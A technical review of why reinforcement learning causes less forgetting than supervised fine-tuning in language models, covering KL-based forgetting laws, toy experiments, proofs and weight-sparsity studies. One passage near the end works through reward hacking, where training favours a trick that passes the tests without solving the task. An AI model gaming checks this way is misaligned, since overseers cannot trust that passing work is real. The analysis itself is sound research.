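Shenfeld and colleagues propose an "empirical forgetting law" that, whatever the training method, the base-to-tuned KL on prompts from the new task predicts how much the model loses on old tasks. If the law holds, researchers could estimate forgetting by measuring KL on the new task alone, without having to list everything a large model already knows, which is impossible.

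ParityMNIST is a small experiment for testing the cause of forgetting without the compute that language models require. It uses two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing).

1. They took a small neural network with ten possible outputs and trained it on 500 images from each collection. For digits, the network had to give any digit of the same parity. An image of a 4 was correct as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the training label was a random choice among these five.
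2. They continued training on the digits alone, using either RL or SFT. RL rewarded any answer of the right parity. SFT used fixed labels, for example 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit.
3. They measured how much accuracy the network lost on the clothing images, which played the role of old abilities.
4. They repeated this with 15 learning rates and other settings, and also tested the networks partway through training. This gave about 500 results for each method.

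The parity task, like language tasks, has many equally good solutions. In an invented example, the starting network sees an even digit and gives each even label 18% and each odd label 2%, so it is right 90% of the time. It could reach 99% by giving each even label 19.8% and each odd label 0.2%, or by giving the label 0 a probability of 95%, the other four even labels 1% each and the odd labels 0.2% each. The base-to-tuned KL is 0.14 nats for the first solution and 2.01 for the second. Training on the label 0 moves the network toward the second solution, while a reward for parity does not favor 0 over the other even labels.

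RL forgot less than SFT, as in the language experiments. Plotted against base-to-tuned KL, forgetting fell on one curve for both methods. The team also tried a second set of SFT labels, with even digits randomly labeled 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. The two label sets gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting but the same curve of forgetting against KL.

To compare KL with other possible predictors, they fitted a quadratic curve for each and computed R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

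| Measure of how much the network changed | R² |
|---|---|
| Base-to-tuned KL | 0.96 |
| Tuned-to-base KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |

The output distances are all measured on the new task. L1 adds up the absolute changes in the weights, and L2 is based on their squares. Fisher weighting counts changes more heavily in weights that strongly affect outputs on the old task, and the spectral norm measures the largest effect a weight change can have on an input. The weight measures did poorly because some networks had large weight changes without forgetting, while others forgot a lot after small changes. The two KL directions performed similarly,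 so the experiment is better evidence for KL in general than for the base-to-tuned direction.

The link also appeared within single training steps. Updates that caused a larger KL change on the digits tended to point more strongly in a direction that would raise the error on clothing images.

The fit was weaker for language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, pointing out that the errors around the curve average zero. Noise may be the cause, but the zero average doesn't show this, because a least-squares fit with a constant term always has errors that average zero.

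### Changing the labels to test the law

The correlation does not show that KL causes forgetting, since a high learning rate, for instance, could increase both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore tried to reduce KL while keeping the SFT loss. For each digit image, they found the distribution over labels that is always correct and as close as possible to the starting network's. This amounts to taking the starting network's probabilities, setting those of the wrong labels to zero and scaling up the rest. They then ran SFT on labels sampled from this "oracle distribution".

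SFT with the oracle labels forgot less than RL and had the best trade-off of any method tested. In a further test, a network trained with SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched that network on both tasks, within noise. The paper concludes that forgetting depends on which distribution the network ends up with, and that RL matters only because it tends to lead to one close to the starting model's.

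This is the best evidence for the law, but it is difficult to reconcile with the results for Self-SFT. The oracle labels are sampled from the starting model's own distribution, restricted to correct answers. Self-SFT data are produced in almost the same way, by sampling from the starting language model and removing the wrong answers. Yet training on oracle labels produced the least forgetting in ParityMNIST, while Self-SFT produced severe forgetting in language models.

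The size of the output space probably accounts for much of the difference. The digit network chooses among ten labels, so a modest number of samples approximates its output distribution well. A language model can answer a prompt in an enormous number of ways, and Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt. Training on at most five answers teaches the model to repeat them, and most of the distribution they came from is lost. If this is right, an ideal set of SFT labels may exist for language models but be impossible to write down as a fixed dataset. Repeatedly sampling from the current model would be a practical way around this.

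### Where the law fails in language models

Chen and colleagues checked the law on their two smaller models, estimating the KL divergence from the base model to the tuned model with 100 test examples per task. They report the results in an appendix. The table gives KL in their units and drops in percentage points.

| Model and task | Self-SFT KL | Self-SFT drop | SFT KL | SFT drop | GRPO KL | GRPO drop |
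|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

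The law correctly predicts that GRPO forgets least, since GRPO has both the smallest KL and the smallest drop in all six rows. The law is much worse at ranking SFT and Self-SFT. In four of the six rows, the method with the larger KL forgot less. Two of these reversals, of 1.1 and 2.1 points, are small enough to be noise. The other two are less likely to be noise. On MMLU, the Llama model lost 5.7 points more with Self-SFT than with SFT despite a smaller KL, and on Countdown, the Qwen model lost 10 points more with SFT than with Self-SFT despite a slightly smaller KL.

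KL values are also hard to compare across tasks. The Llama model moved a KL of 70.6 from its starting point during GRPO on Countdown and forgot nothing, while the Qwen model moved only 3.0 during Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. Values in the hundreds are almost certainly sums over all the tokens of a response, so a task with long answers can produce a large KL even if each token's probability changes little.

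Across all 18 runs, Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 between KL and the drop, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. Pooling tasks with such different scales makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Within each task, the correlations calculated from their figures are about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, though with only six runs each. Much of the within-task correlation comes from the wide gap between GRPO and the SFT methods. On Countdown, the positive correlation disappears without the GRPO runs.

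The table may not refute the law, because Shenfeld and colleagues are mainly interested in solutions that perform equally well on the new task, whereas Chen and colleagues trained every run for two epochs without matching accuracy. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which studies models that act as their own teachers, explicitly assumes that the law holds for policies with equal success on the new task. It then derives that certain mismatches between teacher and starting model must cause extra forgetting, but it does not test the law.

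### KL on the new task or the old ones

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object to the law on different grounds. They argue that forgetting depends on how a model's behavior changes on old tasks, and that KL on the new task can stand in for this only when the two kinds of prompt are similar enough. They prove a bound:

|change in average reward on the old task| ≤ B √(H·D/2).

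Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the average KL per token between the old policy and the new one, measured on the old task's prompts and the old policy's responses to them. H·D is therefore the KL for whole responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, a whole-response KL of 0.02 nats limits the change in accuracy to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound no longer constrains accuracy. A small enough drift on old tasks therefore guarantees retention, but a larger drift need not cause forgetting.

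Nothing equivalent holds for KL on the new task. A network could answer math problems almost as before and still change its answers to medical questions. Shenfeld and colleagues find it surprising that KL on the new task is enough to predict forgetting, and say they cannot explain why a larger shift there disrupts older knowledge. The missing explanation matters for human priors because a small KL on math prompts does not guarantee that a model's answers to moral or personal questions have stayed the same.

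To test how well RL retains old tasks, Luo and colleagues assembled five recent sets of image questions, on medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and finance. They argue that earlier studies made retention look too easy by using datasets that models had probably seen in pretraining. They trained vision-language models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the five tasks in sequence. In the 4-billion-parameter model, RL still forgot, though again less than SFT. Average accuracy fell from 59.3% just after learning each task to 48.5% after all five under GRPO, and from 62.8% to 40.3% under SFT. On other standard benchmarks, the model's average fell from 59.5 to 53.1 after GRPO and to 44.9 after SFT.

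They also tried GRPO with a KL penalty on the new task's prompts and conclude that it does not reliably help. It lowered accuracy just after training on each task and had no consistent effect on final accuracy. Yet their figures show less forgetting with the penalty in both models where they compared the two:

| Model and method | Accuracy just after each task | Accuracy at the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
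| 4 billion parameters, no penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion parameters, penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| 2 billion parameters, no penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2 billion parameters, penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |

In the smaller model, the penalty reduced learning so much that there was less to forget. In the larger one, it reduced learning by less than a point and the fall by more than four points, as expected from the law.

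This still tests a penalty, not the law itself. Luo and colleagues describe Shenfeld's team as crediting GRPO's KL penalty, but that team trained its language models without the penalty and credited the pull of on-policy data. GRPO's penalty also uses the tuned-to-base KL, while the law uses the base-to-tuned KL. Testing the law requires measuring KL on new and old prompts in the same runs and comparing how well each predicts forgetting.

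Luo and colleagues measured drift on old tasks for two methods: GSPO, a later relative of GRPO, and their own method, CPO, which penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. CPO produced much less drift on those tasks and raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. This result suggests that some weights matter far more to old abilities than others, which could explain why Shenfeld's team had found that total weight change predicts forgetting poorly.

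## Theory: why reward training favors nearby solutions, and how far away the nearest can be

Training a model on its own answers usually leaves it close to where it started, and several teams have tried to prove why. Their proofs only partly explain this. Reward training favors nearby solutions, but ordinary gradient steps don't reliably end at the nearest one. The nearest solution can also be far away, because its distance grows as the problems get harder for the starting model.

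### Keeping only the right answers

Rejection sampling draws answers from the starting model and throws away the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove (Lemma 5.1) that the remaining answers follow the distribution closest to the starting model, measured by tuned-to-base KL, among all distributions that contain only right answers.

The proof is short. Let S be the set of right answers to a prompt, and let p be the starting model's success rate, the total probability that π0 gives to S. Rejection sampling gives the same distribution as the oracle labels in ParityMNIST, with the probability of each right answer divided by p. Call it π0(·|S). For any policy π that always succeeds,

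KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖π0(·|S)) − log p.

Only the first term on the right depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π0(·|S).

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.4 (right), 0.1 (right) and 0.5 (wrong). Rejection sampling changes these to 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which is 0.69 nats from the starting model. A policy that always gave the first answer would also always succeed, but it would be −ln 0.4 = 0.92 nats away. One that always gave the second would be 2.30 nats away.

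The closest policy therefore keeps the starting model's preferences among right answers, here 4 to 1, but not every feature of its responses. Suppose a model reasons in everyday English 60% of the time and in terse notation 40% of the time, and that on some hard problem English succeeds 1% of the time and notation 3%. English then accounts for 0.006 out of 0.018 successful responses, or a third. Even the closest successful policy therefore uses the humanlike style only 33% of the time, down from 60%, although the reward did not depend on style. If both styles had succeeded equally often, English would have stayed at 60%.

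### The distance to the nearest solution

The same identity gives the minimum distance a model must move to always succeed, which can be large if it rarely succeeds at the start. Since a KL divergence is never negative, no policy that always succeeds can be closer to the starting model than −log p, where p is the starting model's success rate. This minimum is 0.69 nats for a problem the model already solves half the time, 4.6 for one it solves 1% of the time, and 13.8 for one it solves once in a million attempts.

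Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma and convergence theorem both concern tuned-to-base KL, whereas their empirical forgetting law uses base-to-tuned KL. At any given success rate below 100%, the same policy is nearest in both directions. It keeps the starting model's proportions among the right answers and among the wrong ones, but its distance from the starting model depends on the direction. The base-to-tuned distance to a policy that never fails is infinite if the starting model ever failed, so the table compares the two directions at 99% success.

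| Starting success rate | Tuned-to-base KL, 100% success | Tuned-to-base KL, 99% success | Base-to-tuned KL, 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| One in a million | 13.82 | 13.62 | 4.61 |

Learning to solve a problem that the base model solves once in a million tries moves the model barely further in base-to-tuned KL than learning one it solves once in a hundred, but three times as far in tuned-to-base KL. So if the forgetting law holds exactly as Shenfeld and colleagues state it, learning very hard problems may cause little more forgetting than learning moderately hard ones. If tuned-to-base KL matters more, forgetting keeps increasing with difficulty. The digit experiment did not separate the effects of the two directions.

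These distances are minimums for a single prompt, and a minimum calculated from the average success rate across prompts can be too low. If a model solves half of its prompts 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average success rate is 25.5%, which gives a minimum of 1.37 nats. The true minimum, averaged over prompts, is the mean of 0.69 and 4.61, or 2.65 nats.

Since RL can only reinforce answers that the model samples, it would have to reach a one-in-a-million answer in stages, with each stage making the next easier. Suppose the reward tightens twenty times and each time accepts half of what the model currently produces. Each stage moves the policy only 0.69 nats from the one before, but the policy ends 13.9 nats from where it started, because halving twenty times leaves about one in a million. Comparing each stage only with the one before would miss this total change.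 Data from long runs are needed to determine what happens to old abilities over such a run.

### From rejection sampling to gradient descent

RL adjusts the weights a little after each batch, rather than discarding wrong answers and copying the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues connect the two methods in Theorem 5.2, which states that policy gradient training with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to the policy closest to π0 among the always-successful policies the model can represent.

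They prove it by splitting training into two alternating steps:

1. Take the current policy and keep only its right answers. By Lemma 5.1, this gives the nearest always-successful distribution, q.
2. Move the model as close as possible to q by minimizing KL(q‖π).

With rewards of 1 and 0, policy gradient training amounts to SFT on the model's own right answers, so each update is a small move in step 2. Repeating the two steps is a version of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method with known convergence results.

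This result requires strong assumptions. The available policies must form an exponential family (a mathematically convenient class of distributions) in which every answer keeps some probability, and the family must include a policy that always succeeds. Step 2 must also be exact each time, or have errors that add up to a finite total. The paper acknowledges that neural networks do not generally form such a family and that this may prevent exact convergence.

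The assumptions also conflict. If every answer keeps some probability, so do the wrong ones, and no policy in the family always succeeds. The theorem makes sense only if we also allow policies that the family can approach but not reach. With that change, the theorem holds for the three answers above when step 2 is exact, and one round changes their probabilities from 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

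Small gradient steps give a different result. Suppose the model stores a score θ for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so that each probability is proportional to e^θ. The policy gradient for answer a is then

π_a (r_a − J),

where r_a is the answer's reward and J is the current success rate. At the start J is 0.5, so the three scores change in proportion to +0.20, +0.05 and −0.25. The likelier right answer gets four times the push of the other, although both earn the same reward, and the ratio between them rises above 4 to 1. The next update starts from the new ratio. Step 1 now keeps the right answers of the changed policy, so nothing pulls the ratio back.

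For very small steps, we can work out where training ends. The value of e^(−θ), where θ is an answer's score, falls at the same rate for both right answers, so the difference between the two values stays fixed. If the scores start as the logarithms of the probabilities, that difference is 1/0.1 − 1/0.4 = 7.5. As the first answer's score grows without limit, its e^(−θ) goes to zero, while the second answer's can't go below 7.5. The second answer's score therefore levels off, and its probability goes to zero.

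| Success rate | First right answer | Second right answer | Ratio | Tuned-to-base KL | Smallest possible KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 0.400 | 0.100 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.816 | 0.084 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.958 | 0.032 | 30 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 99.9% | 0.988 | 0.011 | 93 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 100% (limit) | 1 | 0 | – | 0.92 | 0.69 |

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because plain gradient steps break its condition on errors. After t steps, the wrong answer's probability is roughly proportional to 1/t. The error left in each step 2 is at least that large, so the total error grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does.

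Even a finite total error doesn't guarantee that the policy converges to the nearest solution, although Shenfeld and colleagues state that it does. Suppose the first round gives probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, an error of only 0.009 nats. If every later round is exact, the policy stays at 0.85 and 0.15, because each round preserves the existing ratio. The limit is therefore close to the nearest solution but not equal to it.

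Cheng and colleagues, who model RL differently, also note that without a KL penalty, the policy keeps only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. GRPO's normalization wouldn't prevent this collapse, because it changes the average size of the update on a prompt but not its direction.

A KL penalty does prevent it. Chen and colleagues use a formula from earlier work, which says that with a penalty of strength β on the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π0(y) e^(r/β). Every right answer gets the same multiplier, so the ratio returns to 4 to 1. The penalty does much less to limit the distance. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.05, at which moving 13.8 nats adds a penalty of 0.69 but gains almost 1 in reward. Taken literally, the formula implies that a model that starts out solving a problem one time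 in a million would still end up solving it 99.8% of the time. GRPO rescales rewards, so its exact threshold will differ.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without a penalty, so their theorem doesn't quite describe their own runs. A language model also uses the same weights for all its answers, so its drift may be weaker or stronger than in a table of three scores. Such drift would be hard to detect, because a model that has switched from one correct method to another scores the same on the benchmark. The drift would matter mainly to someone who wants to know whether the model still reasons in the ways it learned from people.

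### Old and new behavior as two peaks

Chen and colleagues explain RL's advantage over SFT through the KL objective each one minimizes. SFT minimizes forward KL, which heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything in the data, so the model spreads its probability out. RL minimizes reverse KL, which penalizes a model for putting probability where the target has little, so the model can settle on one peak of the target and ignore the others. RL forgets less than SFT even though this reasoning predicts the opposite, so Chen and colleagues ran simulations on a number line to find out why.

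Their target had two peaks. The peak at −3 held 75% of the probability and represented old behavior, and the peak at 3.5 held 25% and represented the new task. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the model's curve overlapped each peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped once the overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

The first model had a single peak, which started at −3.2, so it could reach the new peak only by leaving the old one. Its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the RL objective, so RL caused more forgetting.

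Chen and colleagues then gave the model two peaks, one near the old behavior and a smaller spare one at 0.5. RL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one almost intact. SFT drew probability away from the old peak, and the overlap fell by 0.12. They argue that the two-peak case is closer to a real language model, which already has many kinds of behavior to build on.

The simulation also reproduces the problem of learning rates. SFT reached the new peak at a learning rate fifteen times RL's, but not at RL's own rate. RL also began to forget when Chen and colleagues increased the distance between the spare peak and its target from 3 units to between 4 and 6. Distant targets are therefore more disruptive than near ones on a number line, as they are with −log p.

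Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved theorems about the two-peak picture. Here β is the share of probability that the model gives to old behavior. When the peaks don't overlap and SFT uses only new data, its loss is −log(1 − β) plus a term that doesn't depend on β. The loss rises with β, so it is lowest at β = 0, however well the model represents the old behavior.

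For RL they assume a target that keeps a share α of old behavior. The part of the loss that depends on β is then

β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log[(1 − β)/(1 − α)],

which is zero at β = α, so the best policy keeps the right share. The old peak also barely moves. The push on it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 6. Their proof that training actually reaches the best policy covers only runs that start near it.

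The result of the comparison is partly built in, because the RL target contains the old behavior and the SFT data don't. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a share λ of the SFT examples are old, SFT keeps exactly a share λ of old behavior. An RL target without old behavior would drive β to zero, just as SFT does without old examples.

Whether the target distribution in real RL contains the old behavior depends on the reward. Suppose the old behavior starts with 75% of the probability on the new task's prompts and gets a reward of 0, while the new behavior gets 1. With Chen and colleagues' penalty strength of 0.05, the formula for the best policy gives the old behavior a probability of about six in a billion. On those prompts, old behavior survives only if it is also rewarded. Most of what a language model knows concerns other prompts, which the two-peak model can't represent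 because it has no prompts.

RL can lose old behavior by chance even when the target includes it. If the model currently produces old behavior 1% of the time, a batch of 128 samples contains none of it 28% of the time. At 0.1%, this rises to 88%. Such a batch updates the model as if only new behavior mattered, which Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call "old-mode starvation". They suggest adding a few stored examples of old behavior to each batch and reweighting the samples to keep the average update the same. If 5% of samples come from storage, the chance of a batch without old behavior is at most 0.14%.

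They also analyze TTT-Discover, which trains a model while it works on one hard problem. Like other on-policy methods, it samples from the current model, and it also penalizes KL divergence from a fixed reference. In their analysis, if the penalty is too weak, the model can still put all its probability on whichever behavior gets more reward. On-policy sampling alone therefore doesn't guarantee retention, even in this simple setting.

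### Which strategies survive, and where

Cheng and colleagues' theory is the only one of these that describes what happens on prompts outside the training set. They treat a response as a choice of strategy followed by an answer that carries it out. Only some strategies are valid for each prompt. The model chooses among all strategies with a softmax over fixed features of the prompt, and prompts with similar features influence each other.

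Their Theorem 4.1 gives the probability of choosing strategy z on a new prompt x′ after training:

π(z|x′) ∝ π0(z|x′) × ∏ [π(z|x_i)/π0(z|x_i)]^c(x′,x_i),

where the product runs over the training prompts x_i and c measures how much the features of x′ overlap with those of x_i. If training has made one strategy 100 times likelier relative to another on a training prompt, and the overlap is 0.5, the shift on the new prompt is 100^0.5, or tenfold. At an overlap of zero there is no shift. A weak overlap matters more as the change on the training prompts grows: a millionfold shift and an overlap of 0.1 still give a fourfold change.

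With a vanishingly small KL penalty and unlimited training, training leaves only the strategies with the most total support from the training prompts. A strategy's support is the sum over the prompts where it is valid, each weighted by its overlap. The remaining strategies keep their relative probabilities from the starting model.

Suppose a model answers a history question by recalling facts with probability 0.5, reasoning step by step with probability 0.3 and eliminating options with probability 0.2. It then trains on mathematics, where reasoning and elimination work but recall doesn't, and the history question overlaps positively with the training prompts. After training, the model answers the history question by reasoning with probability 0.6 and by elimination with probability 0.4, which keeps their original 3 to 2 ratio. The chance of using a valid strategy falls from 0.5 to zero if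 the question needs recall, and doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 if it needs reasoning. If even one of the similar training prompts accepted reasoning but not elimination, elimination would disappear too.

So RL can cause forgetting even when it preserves the starting model's preferences exactly as in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem. Cheng and colleagues use this to explain how the same mathematics training could help a model at some tasks and hurt it at others.

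In this model, SFT removes more strategies than RL because it keeps only those that the examples demonstrate. If every example reasons step by step, SFT removes elimination as well as recall. But on a question that needs step-by-step reasoning, SFT ends with a valid strategy every time and RL only 60% of the time. Cheng and colleagues cite the Qwen SFT model's better result on graduate-level science as a case where SFT was not worse.

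They also looked for a change of strategy in real responses. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base and from a version of it trained with RL on mathematics, then used a language model to sort the answers by method. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the RL model. On one programming question, the base model's answers used three methods, and all 16 of the RL model's answers used the same one of those three.

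About 13% of the RL responses used a method that didn't appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that RL creates new methods, since a method the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. The narrowing is consistent both with RL mostly reweighting existing strategies and with the collapse onto the most likely right answer, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

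### Cases outside the theorems

Cheng and colleagues assume that a prompt's features stay fixed during training and that different training prompts have unrelated features, though they say the second assumption can be loosened. In a real network, training changes the features, so unrelated prompts may become related. In their theory, training on one prompt does not change the model's response to another if their features have zero overlap, but nobody has shown that a question about grief or fairness has zero overlap with a mathematics problem. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem treats one prompt at a time, so it does not cover effects between prompts.

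Their set S contains whatever the grader accepts, whether or not it is correct. Suppose that a model solves a programming task properly once in 10,000 attempts and, once in 1,000, finds a trick that passes the tests without solving it. Of the policies that always earn the reward, the one closest to the starting model uses the trick 91% of the time, because the starting model already used the trick ten times as often as the proper solution.

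The proofs also assume a single reward that never changes. Developers may train a model on one kind of task after another, with each stage starting from the policy the last one produced. In the three-answer example, suppose the reward changes after training so that only the second answer is rewarded. The nearest solution would still give that answer 20% of the time, and eight attempts would include it 83% of the time. The policy that plain gradient steps produce at 99.9% success gives it about 1% of the time, and eight attempts would include it only 8% of the time. The earlier training would not have lowered performance on the old reward, but it would have made the new one much harder to learn.

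## Evidence inside the network: changed weights and preserved circuits

Besides studying a model's outputs, researchers have looked inside the network, either by comparing its weights before and after training or by finding the components that perform a task and checking whether they are still there after training. Results from both kinds of study look better for RL than for SFT, but they are weaker evidence of retention than they first seem. RL tends to change weights by smaller amounts than SFT, but the better-known finding that it leaves most weights unchanged is largely an effect of rounding.

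### Counting the weights that change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten released models with the versions their developers had started from. They measured update sparsity, the share of weights that stay the same:

sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights) / (total number of weights).

Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after RL. In three models that had gone through SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

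Their definition of RL is broad enough to include preference training such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers. Six of the ten models used this kind of training. The other four trained on answers they generated during training, and 68.5% to 86.0% of their weights were unchanged.

The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on the tolerance used to compare them. Mukherjee and colleagues compared weights stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. This hides changes to small weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ in their appendix, the unchanged share fell from 96.0% to 71.8%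 for one preference-trained model and from 80.8% to 52.5% for one trained with PPO, an older RL algorithm. For a GRPO model it barely changed, from 68.5% to 68.1%.

Zhu and colleagues instead used a relative test that treats two weights as equal if they differ by at most 0.1%. Neighboring bfloat16 values always differ by more than that, so only identical weights count as equal. In a newer set of models, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. In the fairest comparison, between two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base that had reached similar math performance, RL left 68.3% unchanged and SFT left 18.8%. The gap between the methods is therefore present in the stored weights, though the percentages are less stable than the original range suggests.

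Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar share of changed weights in nearly every layer, except the normalization layers, which hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a less even pattern in 7-billion-parameter models, where most RL updates were in the middle layers and SFT also changed the output layer heavily.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had over 99% of the maximum rank in the four models they list. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it changes a weight matrix. The high rank is weak evidence that the changes are complex, because even a simple change usually becomes nearly full-rank once a computer rounds each entry separately.

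### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the changed weights account for everything the model learned from RL. They recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, returned to the starting model, froze the weights that had not changed, and repeated the training with the same data and settings. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an on-policy RL method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps.

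The models retrained with some weights frozen did at least as well as the originals. For DPO, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 41.9% after retraining, compared with 40.3% for the original model. For PRIME, average accuracy on competition mathematics was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for the original. So the frozen weights did not need to change for the model to learn the task.

The team also claims that retraining produces nearly the same model, since 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights keep their starting values and, by definition, the original run had barely moved them. If 77% of the weights were frozen in PRIME, as the sparsity of the released model would imply, only about 59% of the unfrozen weights matched (13.5 of the remaining 23 percentage points).

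Every weight matched within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. But at the paper's learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far. Many of the starting model's weights might therefore pass this test too, and the paper doesn't report how many do.

### Which training leaves weights unchanged

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the sparsity comes mainly from training on answers close to what the model would already write, rather than from RL itself. This resembles the argument that on-policy data explains low forgetting, but their evidence concerns changes in weights, not whether the model keeps its abilities.

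| Model | Training | Answers close to the model's own | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same, with answers sampled again during training | Yes | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO after SFT on similar data | Yes | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT on outside answers | No | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO on outside answers | No | 6.8% |
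| Zephyr 7B | DPO on outside answers | No | 7.7% |

A KL penalty hardly mattered. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

The top two rows of the table are hard to reconcile with the idea that sparse updates protect old abilities. Self-SFT, in the first row, has the sparsest updates, and refreshing its answers makes the updates less sparse. Yet in Chen and colleagues' tests, Self-SFT caused severe forgetting unless the answers were refreshed. The two teams used different models and settings, and neither measured both sparsity and forgetting. But a method can apparently leave over 90% of weights unchanged and still belong to a family that forgets heavily.

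### How rounding hides small updates

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the sparsity comes from training in a low-precision number format. They observed the same sparsity in their own RL runs, but when they repeated the training in float32, a more precise 32-bit format, the updates were no longer sparse and the resulting models performed identically.

The arithmetic shows why. Bfloat16 has seven bits for the digits of a number, so it can represent 2⁷ = 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (about 0.0156) and 2⁻⁵ (about 0.0313). Neighboring values there are

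2⁻⁶ / 128 = 2⁻¹³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴

apart. The computer rounds to the nearest value, so a weight that starts exactly on one must move by more than half this gap, about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, before the stored number changes. Adam, the standard optimizer, usually moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. RL learning rates are often around 10⁻⁶, so a single step covers about a sixtieth of the necessary distance and rounds away.

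If the weights exist only in bfloat16, every such step is lost. Even a thousand steps in the same direction leave the weight unchanged, although in float32 they would move it by 0.001, or about eight gaps. Most developers instead keep a float32 master copy and round it to bfloat16 each time they run the model. Small steps then accumulate in the master copy, and the bfloat16 weight changes on the 62nd step in the same direction. At the SFT learning rate that Cheng and colleagues used, 5 × 10⁻⁵, it changes on the second step.

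Several later studies support this explanation. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, and most of the sparsity disappeared. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step. This contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues' view that around 70% of weights remain untouched throughout training.

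The most direct measurement comes from Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO and compared the weights before and after each update sent to the copies of the model that generate answers. The share that changed depended on the number format:

| Format | Weights that changed per update |
|---|---|
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |
| Bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP16 (16-bit, with more digits than bfloat16) | 2.43% |
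| Float32 | 99.46% |

RL changes nearly every weight, but most of the changes are so small that the weights look unchanged when rounded to bfloat16.
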